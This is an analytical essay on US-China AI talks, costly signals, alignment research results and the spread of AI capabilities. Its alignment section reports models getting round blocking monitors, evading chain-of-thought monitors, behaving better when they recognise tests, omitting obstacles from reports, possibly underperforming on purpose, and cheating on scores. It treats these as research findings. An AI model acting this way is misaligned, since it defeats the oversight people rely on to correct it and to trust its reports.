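In a discussion covered by China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), experts at the Brookings Institution in Washington had named two results that would make the round worthwhile: a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, considered both feasible, but neither has visibly happened.

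The silence should somewhat lower confidence that the two governments are serious. If serious governments would have held and announced the round of talks by now 80% of the time, and governments looking for a good headline 60% of the time, then silence is twice as likely from governments looking for a headline (40% versus 20%). A reader who had thought the two explanations equally likely would now put the chance that the governments are serious at 33%. An announcement in the next few weeks that the talks had taken place would undo most of that fall.

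### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the understanding as covering "any military decisions" at one point and only "major" military actions at another. The first version would restrict a drone that chooses its own target, but the second might not.

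China's account is different again, broader and less definite than Bessent's. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report did not mention an agreement on military AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

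The missing text matters because publication is the easiest way to bind a leader to an agreement. If both governments had published the same sentence, each could later have quoted it against the other. With only Bessent's account on record, Beijing can say it agreed to something vaguer.

A minor discrepancy from September shows why one side's account of an agreement calls for caution. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" in both its announcement that day and its report from Shenzhen. Either Beijing had not agreed to change its own usage, or it had agreed but did not make the change.

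### Competition in the same months

On 8 September, less than three weeks before the dialogue was announced, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation. China called the accusation groundless. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

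The chip restrictions cost American companies sales, so by Fearon's reasoning they are more informative than any of the joint statements. They show that Washington will accept losses to keep its lead, and so far it has given up much less to reduce shared risks. Bessent expressed the same priority when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

American chip restrictions don't prove that Washington would refuse mutual limits on AI. A government that wanted such limits might still restrict chips before reaching an agreement, partly to have something to trade away later. Beijing has ordered few of the chips it is allowed to buy, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed to China's effort to build its own supply. A domestic supply would help China withstand American restrictions, but it would also help China break an agreement, so outsiders cannot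 tell from this effort what Beijing intends.

### Rules at home

A government's rules for its own companies are signals too. A government that cannot stop its companies from doing something cannot credibly promise another government that they won't. American negotiators had this problem in the Council of Europe talks because they had no domestic law to support a promise about private firms.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the main American effort so far, is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, three days after the announcement of the dialogue with China. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the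 companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors will check.

The government gives up almost nothing under the accord, and the companies only pay fees and accept some exposure, so a company that planned to race regardless could easily sign it. But the deadlines are useful because observers can see whether the companies meet them. An auditor's report that delayed a profitable model would be far stronger evidence than the signatures, and a Chinese official would be right to wait for such a report.

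Congress could tie the country's hands more firmly, since a later president would need new legislation to undo a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would demand of American companies:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
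- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Beijing would learn the most about Washington's intentions if Washington ever used the last power, because a government that meant to win at any cost would not slow its own companies.

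So far these are only proposals, as is the AI Kill Switch Act, and a member of Congress risks little by introducing a bill. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Members of the president's own party risk more by supporting such bills than his opponents do, so it is notable that the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Trump's signature would be stronger evidence still, because he has said he does not want more guardrails.

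China already has binding rules on AI. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can make a company change or withdraw a product. This is good evidence that the government can restrain China's AI companies when it wants to.

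China's 2023 AI rules are poor evidence that Beijing would accept limits on frontier AI. They require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a government concerned only with political control would have written much the same rules. They also exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they might not cover a dangerous internal model like the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

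### What each act is worth

The table rates these acts by the same standard as the worked example. The ratings are judgements. The fourth column matters as much as the second, because a state risks little by doing something it can quietly undo.

| Act | Cost | What it revealed | How easily the state could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Almost none | Neither leader wanted to defend the opposite | Secretly, at any time |
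| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Officials' time | Both leaders wanted people to see them talking | By not scheduling a meeting |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Little to create, perhaps much to use | Little until someone sends an alert | By not answering |
| Chip restrictions, November 2026 | Lost American sales | Washington will pay to keep its lead | By an administrative decision |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | Almost none | Washington wanted to announce it more than Beijing did | Secretly, at any time |
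| White House accord, September 2026 | Modest, mostly for companies | Little until auditors report | Companies or the president could drop it |
| Bills in Congress | Little before a vote | Some legislators want binding rules | They lapse in January |
| China's 2023 rules | Real, for companies | Beijing can control its firms | The government could change or waive them |

Nothing in the table resembles Gorbachev's troop cuts. Each act of cooperation listed required a small enough sacrifice that a government intending to cheat on a later agreement could still have made it. The acts are therefore consistent with both good and bad faith, and should barely change a reader's view of the two governments.

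### Hopeful readings

Optimists mostly accept that the promises have little substance, but argue that governments have to start with promises like these. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might start with easy subjects to build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

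Sun Chenghao makes a stronger argument for the incident channel. He told Lim and Kok that it doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that both are vulnerable. A government can want to know whether a cyberattack came from a runaway AI system even if it believes nothing else its rival says. The channel could prevent a war even if neither side learned anything from it about the other's willingness to accept a cap.

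Repeated meetings may also matter. Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, told ABC News that meetings between lower-level officials and between the two militaries could do more than the leaders' friendship to make the relationship last. Each meeting takes little effort, but continuing to attend, answer questions and share test results takes sustained effort, known as an installment cost, and outsiders can see when a government stops.

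### Doubts about Beijing

American sceptics think Beijing talks to gain time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) says that Xi's emphasis on stability seemed designed to extend the trade truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls. The Heritage Foundation (2026) advised Washington to use the September summit to check whether China had done what it promised in May. That approach is sensible for AI too, because whether a state kept its earlier promises is better evidence of its intentions than the wording of a new one.

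Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage.

A government that fears losing a race has a real reason to want limits on it, so both sets of commentators are wrong to treat weakness as a sign of insincerity. The government's rival should worry about how long that reason would last. If Beijing wanted a cap only until its chips improved, it might comply fully for five years and then leave, and no signal it sent at the signing would reveal that.

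James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for AI at this stage. He told a Brookings audience that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. If he is right, a Chinese refusal of binding limits could reflect disagreement about the danger rather than a plan to exploit American restraint.

### Doubts about Washington

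Chinese officials have reason to ask whether the United States would stay in an AI treaty, although American discussions usually focus on whether China would cheat. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and by 2026 the United States and Iran had been at war. It has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

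In theory, democratic leaders can commit themselves more firmly than authoritarian ones, because opponents, courts and the press can punish them for breaking a promise. This scrutiny also makes it harder for an American government to hide a project. But elections bring in leaders who feel no obligation to keep their predecessors' promises and may have campaigned against them. A Chinese official might therefore trust the United States not to cheat secretly on an agreement but still expect it to withdraw.

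Training restrictions might have to last for decades, but Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen covered only their time in office. He said the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and his term ends in January 2029. The trade truce between the two governments runs only to 10 January 2027, even after a two-month extension.

Responsibility is also split within the US government. Bessent's Treasury runs the AI dialogue, the Commerce Department restricts chip exports, and their heads have differed over how strict to be. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether a promise from one department would bind the other.

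A ratified treaty would be some evidence that a country means what it says. It can work in both of the ways Fearon describes, and Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats commitment and signalling as two of the main ways in which international institutions might influence states. Two thirds of the Senate would have to approve an American treaty. Winning that approval takes any president a lot of political effort, and making the effort would reveal something about American intentions. The treaty would be weaker as a constraint on later presidents, because past presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate.

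### Steps that would reveal more

Honest governments could send better signals without first agreeing on a cap. Some of these steps are small enough for Trump and Xi to consider when they next meet, in Miami in mid-December:

- Either government could use the incident channel to report a serious failure that its rival had not discovered.
- They could publish identical texts on military AI, which would cost little but would end the argument over what they had agreed.
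- They could let engineers from both countries try to break out of the same test environment. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another speaker at Brookings, suggested exchanges on how to build environments that really contain a model.
- Congress could pass a law that covers models companies use only internally, and Beijing could extend its own rules to them.

Researchers from Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, so they could help design such an exchange. Giving a rival's engineers access to one isolated computer would expose few secrets, and either government could stop after the first visit. If one did, the other would have learned something about its intentions with much less harm than a broken treaty would cause.

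## Alignment research results and the case for limits

Distrustful governments would need an agreement less if AI developers could make their models reliably safe without one. Alignment experiments are the most direct evidence on whether they can. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its models misbehaved much less in tests but also showed more signs of recognising that they were being tested.

### Deception and disobedience

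OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on abilities and safety tests, with each major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach that July. Several tests set up situations that could lead a model to overstep its task.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
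| Looked for a way past an access warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden shortcut planted in a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so it cannot have trained the model to pass them.

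The company also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had an AI monitor look for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

But the monitor judged each attempt from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. OpenAI had found elsewhere that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so some of the fall may have occurred because Astra's written reasoning revealed less, rather than because its behaviour improved.

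GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

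An optimist can point out that developers found the fault before release and mostly corrected it with instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the problem harder as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement. If such a model leaves things out of its reports, its supervisors are less likely to notice a mistake before other work depends on it.

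Cheating rates also differ widely between companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An opponent of limits can cite this as evidence that good engineering reduces cheating without a treaty. A supporter can reply that a voluntary approach is not enough, because a single careless developer could release a dangerous model.

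Cheating also distorts measurements of what a model can do. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested in the same way. METR's estimate of Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. A treaty that imposed limits at a measured level of ability would have the same measurement problem.

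### When a model recognises the test

In February 2026, five months before the breach, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* from Bengio's team said it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The report judged that current systems could not yet permanently escape human control but were improving in relevant areas.

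OpenAI calls one form of this behaviour "metagaming", reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the work instead of only doing it. The company notes that metagaming is not harmful by itself but may stop appearing in a model's written reasoning as training continues. Researchers who count only the cases they can read would then underestimate how often it happens.

A worked example shows why this matters. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. A pass is then about 3.2 times as likely from a safe model:

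0.95 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.2

A reader who had thought it equally likely that the model was safe or unsafe should now think it 76% likely to be safe. But if an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well, it might pass 80% of the time:

0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2

If a safe model fails a test 5% of the time and an unsafe one fails 20% of the time, a pass raises a reader's confidence that the model is safe only from 50% to 54%. A failure is still informative, because it lowers that confidence from 50% to 20%. Running more tests may not help much, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others built the same way.

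Some early evidence of this comes from a real model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

Without the added sentence, a hypothetical model that never cheats is about 1.5 times as likely as Fable 5.2 to make a clean attempt. With the sentence, it is only 1.08 times as likely, so one clean attempt hardly helps to tell the two apart.

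This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. A less worrying explanation is also possible: the sentence may have reminded the model of the rules without prompting it to hide anything. Researchers could test this by replacing the sentence with a plain request not to cheat. If that produced the same fall, the reminder would be the better explanation, and developers could put one in every prompt.

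In its replay of staff tasks, OpenAI tried to account for models recognising that they were being tested. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of attempts, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but it misses any cases where a model recognised the test without writing that down. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thought low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way with so much awareness of testing.

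### Removing bad behaviour

Deception in tests is less alarming if developers can train it away. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to reduce ten measurable faults in small open-weight models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth).

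Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and saw the score before proposing another. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers.

For all ten faults, the leading method improved the model on another test that the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents because the 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

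Despite the improvements, the treated models followed instructions less well in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues used a check to reject methods that damaged other abilities, but it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The agents also cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt.

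If the agents had failed on such well-studied faults, or if the improvements had disappeared on the unseen test, supporters of a long halt would have had a strong new argument. The agents' success counts against MIRI's assumption that nobody can rely on AI to solve alignment, but mainly for faults that people already know how to measure, because an agent cannot improve its score on a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

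The result also supports a shorter halt more than it supports no halt. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. If AI can do safety research this cheaply, governments could learn a lot during a pause of a few months, which is how the AI Futures Project wants to use one.

### Judging which research matters

Much alignment research has no score to improve, so someone has to judge which questions to study and whether an answer is convincing. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested part of this judgment by giving AI models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher.

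A score of 60% on 92 pairs is not clearly better than guessing, because random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty.

A low TASTE score could mean that a model lacks judgement, that it has consistent tastes that differ from the experts', or that it is underperforming on purpose. The score alone cannot show which explanation is right. Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that GPT-6 Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it disliked.

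The experts are also an imperfect standard. Anthropic says the test concentrates on cases where people agree, because researchers often disagree about what is worth doing. A model could therefore score badly by favouring an unpopular idea that turned out to be right. One commenter estimated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

Together with the August experiment, these scores suggest that AI can already do much of the work on a problem that people have defined well, but cannot yet be trusted to choose the problem. Supporters of a halt expect the hardest parts of alignment to require judgement about which problems to work on. A model that scored 77% on a new set of proposals would weaken their case, especially if the proposals it preferred later produced better research.

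### Looking inside the models

Researchers would depend less on tests of behaviour if they could discover a model's aims from its internal workings. Anthropic researchers have developed introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned earlier in training. The technique worked on models that had learned those behaviours in very different ways. It could expose faults that researchers had not thought to test for. But a model may not report every fault, so researchers would need another way to check that the list was complete.

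A better understanding of how models work internally could strengthen the case for or against limits. Suppose researchers found the internal activity that occurs when a model recognises a test. They could suppress that activity and run the test again. If misbehaviour stayed rare, the low rates that developers report would become much stronger evidence of safety. If it rose sharply, those rates would have been misleading and the case for limits would be stronger, but both sides could use the same method to check whether a later fix had worked.

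A model's chain of thought, the part of its thinking that is easiest to inspect, is becoming less informative. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. These tests are better evidence of what the models can do than of what they tend to do. After similar findings in September, OpenAI concluded that researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

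### From small models to larger ones

Methods developed on small models will be useful for superintelligence only if they keep working as models become more capable. Chen and colleagues applied their agents' best methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the improvements persisted. This is encouraging, but the test covered only a small part of the range of model sizes. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, is about 335 times as large as a model with 2 billion, a gap of nearly four successive 4.7-fold increases. Size is also only a rough guide to ability.

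Chen and colleagues also had a weaker AI align a stronger one, which is closer to what developers will need. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It brought that model to an alignment score of 65% in about 60 hours, using only 2,400 examples. The released model, after all of Anthropic's usual alignment training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and they did not test whether such gains survive long further training on other tasks.

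In an earlier experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This imitates the position of people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

share recovered = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

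A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 (Anthropic). The experiment's main limit is that researchers need the correct answers to calculate the score, and people supervising a superintelligence may not have them. Anthropic also used its production training system to apply the agents' best method to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no statistically significant improvement.

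Supporters of limits can cite the Sonnet 4 result as a sign that methods may fail outside the experiments that produced them. But this is only one result, and the method may have suited the original models and data too closely. Opponents can point to the August methods, which kept working on larger models, and to Sonnet 5's success with a model slightly more capable than itself. Those increases in size and capability were small, however, and the researchers could measure the result of each.

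### Is superintelligence a different problem?

If the hardest alignment problems appear only in very capable systems, as MIRI's team expects, success in aligning today's models is weak evidence about superintelligence. A critic can reasonably ask why supporters of limits then treat today's failures as strong evidence, since if current models are relevant, their successes should count too.

The best reply is that failure on today's models can be stronger evidence about whether a method would work on superintelligence than success is. Suppose a method that would work on superintelligence has a 99% chance of working on today's models, and a method that would not has an 80% chance. Success today is then only about 1.24 times as likely for a method that would work on superintelligence, while failure today is 20 times as likely for one that would not.

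So supporters of limits can weigh failures more heavily without contradicting themselves, but only when developers have tried the method. They may not have tried it on some of the models in July's breach.

An opponent can accept the asymmetry and still dispute the 80%. If methods that will fail on superintelligence usually start to fail earlier, on models that people can still control, then the figure is much lower and success today is stronger evidence. At 40%, success today would be about 2.5 times as likely for a method that will work on superintelligence as for one that won't. The opponent can add that developers could approach superintelligence gradually, testing and repairing each generation of models before using it to help align the next.

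Supporters of limits answer that small risks accumulate over many generations. If each of ten independent steps has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Repairs between steps would improve those odds, but only for faults that somebody notices. A model with a hidden fault might also pass it on, because it would be helping to train and test its successor.

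Anthropic researchers found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Developers increasingly use models in teams, so a good test score for a single agent may also overstate the safety of the whole system, even at today's level of ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor have less at stake in this argument, because they rely on controls other than alignment.

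The 80% figure is partly testable, although how well methods will work on superintelligence remains a matter of judgement. Researchers could record the methods that work on one generation of models, apply them unchanged to the next and count how many fail. A gradual increase in failures would support the opponents' view that problems give warning. If methods worked for several generations and then many failed at once, that would make the supporters' fear of a sudden change much more credible.

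### What each side could name in advance

Such experiments would change more minds if people committed themselves before seeing the results. These are results that each side could reasonably name:

| Kind of result | Would weaken the case for limits | Would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in tests | Serious misbehaviour falls tenfold in real use, not only in tests | Test scores improve while misbehaviour in real use rises |
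| Removing it | A repair still works after months of further training | The model goes back to deceiving people when it thinks nobody is testing it |
| Understanding internals | Auditors reliably find hidden aims without knowing what to look for | Auditors approve models that have hidden aims |
| Larger models | An unchanged method works on three successive generations | Most methods that worked on small models fail on larger ones |

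The audit in the third row is the easiest to turn into a fair contest. One team would train 40 capable models and give a random half of them a hidden aim. A second team would try to identify those 20, using any tests or internal measurements. The second team would pass if it sorted at least 36 of the 40 models correctly.

Both sides would have to say beforehand how much a pass should count. A supporter might think that auditors would pass 80% of the time if their methods could find hidden aims in general, and 20% of the time if the methods worked only on aims that people had planted. A pass would then multiply the odds that the methods work in general by four, raising an estimate of 30% to 63%. An opponent who accepted the same figures would have to lower an estimate of 30% to about 10% after a failure.

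Auditors may find deliberately planted aims more easily than aims that arise by accident in training, which is the main reason the supporter's second figure is not close to zero. The organisers could reduce this problem by including models that developed bad habits in ordinary training, provided other researchers had already documented those habits and kept the details from the auditors.

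## Whether advanced AI can be kept from spreading

Alignment work at the leading companies protects people only until a less careful developer catches up. A regime centred on a few states and companies has the same weakness. If everyone else would need ten years to match a capability, those few could keep it from spreading by agreeing among themselves. If others need only three months, the regime must either cover them too or achieve its purpose before they catch up.

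Developers can catch up by four routes, and closing one leaves the others open:

- **Published methods:** they read how a leader solved a problem and repeat the work.
- **Open-weight models:** they download a finished model and build on it.
- **Distillation:** they train their own model on a stronger one's answers.
- **Access to chips:** they buy, rent or smuggle enough processors to train a model themselves. Most proposed treaties concentrate on chips, because the other routes need some too.

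### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight models and closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, by finding when a closed model first reached the score of a newer open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for general ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) did it for cybersecurity. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete.

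| Measure | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI | 93 days |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the leading American one | 177 days |
| Length of task | Best open-weight models | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between open and closed models has no clear trend. The open-weight releases that Raschka highlights, going back to 2024, came out roughly two to six months behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024. Mozilla's figures suggest it is closing again, because the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates lasted, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the 2025 reversal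 is a good reason not to count on that.

Chinese companies also look close to American ones in a test that doesn't use exam questions. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model led Alibaba's by 54 points on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Under the usual scoring formula, a lead of that size means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time.

All these comparisons count time from a model's release. Companies often have stronger unreleased models, as OpenAI did in July's breach, so their true lead is longer. The lag in cybersecurity is about twice Kimi's lag in general ability, so a model can look competitive overall while trailing in the skills most important for a treaty to control.

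The open-weight leaders in the table all come from China or the United States, so an agreement between the two governments could cover every developer listed. An agreement between two or three companies would not last, because the lag is only a few months.

### Copying ideas and building on free models

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers with the most compute tend to make the most notable innovations, which others then replicate. OpenAI and Google, for example, developed the first reasoning models. If that pattern holds, a halt by the leading developers would also slow the others, who would have less to copy.

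Keeping a method secret would probably delay its spread only briefly. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* predicts that a true breakthrough would most likely not stay secret for years, whether it came from a large American company or a tiny university group. But know-how also moves with people, and more of it may be entering the United States than leaving. Epoch AI notes that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, and guesses that this is part of why most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there.

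An open-weight model saves its user nearly all the cost of training. To address this, MIRI's draft agreement sets a separate, lower limit on further training of existing models. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for new models. The draft also lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these chips would reach 10²³ operations in about six months, so their owner could break the limit using only permitted hardware.

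Running a copied model soon becomes easy as well. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Inspectors who watched every data centre would not see copies running on such cards. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

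### The dispute over distillation

Distillation can work with little material. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one early case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. Restrictions on who may buy an AI service do not reliably stop others from getting its answers. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found Chinese military researchers using the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

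On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes resellers called "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from, and bulk subscriptions that teams of developers share. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

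The advisory gives few details that outsiders could check. One is its claim that the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But those two models came out months after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions.

China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as unfounded. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)), though she said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)). Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

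People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) supports the second view, arguing that a stronger model's answers are useful for starting training but that losing them would not greatly hamper Chinese companies. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* adds that developers can now use strong open-weight models as teachers instead of Claude or GPT.

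The best test would be to cut the companies off and see whether they fell further behind. In September, the agencies asked American companies to do roughly that, by detecting suspected distillers and subtly altering the answers they receive. Moonshot published its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. It was 64 days behind, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3. This is weak evidence against the American official's view, because Moonshot may have collected its material earlier or evaded the new defences.

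How much China relies on distilling American models matters for a treaty as well as for trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that because the Chinese distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, China could not easily overtake a United States that paused, because Chinese companies would soon have nothing better to copy. The argument that a pause would hand China the lead therefore depends on distillation being only a modest part of China's success. The case for a halt among the leaders is stronger the more followers depend on them.

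### Chips, lawful and smuggled

American export controls are meant to keep China from getting enough advanced chips to train frontier models, and the Commerce Department tightened them again in November. China's largest data centres look small beside America's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Strange Loop Canon paraphrases Scott Alexander as estimating that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and that export policy could raise that ratio to as much as 30 or lower it to as little as 1.7.

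A tenfold disadvantage in compute should leave Chinese companies further behind than they are. MIRI's team cites a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would need about two years to match that rival's models through efficiency alone, but Kimi trails by about three months. This may be partly because American companies use much of their compute for experiments and for serving customers, so the gap in training compute is smaller than the gap in total compute. Some form of copying probably explains much of the rest.

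Chip controls still have some effect, because distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do and does not remove the need for advanced chips. But distillation weakens the controls by letting a company get more from the chips it has.

Smuggling could weaken them further, but its scale can't be measured from chip records. Of the 1.1 million chips attributed to China without a named owner, smuggled chips can't be distinguished from lawful purchases with poor records. Ten thousand smuggled chips spread among many companies would hardly change China's position, while 100,000 in one hidden place could be used to exceed even the loosest proposed cap on training within a year.

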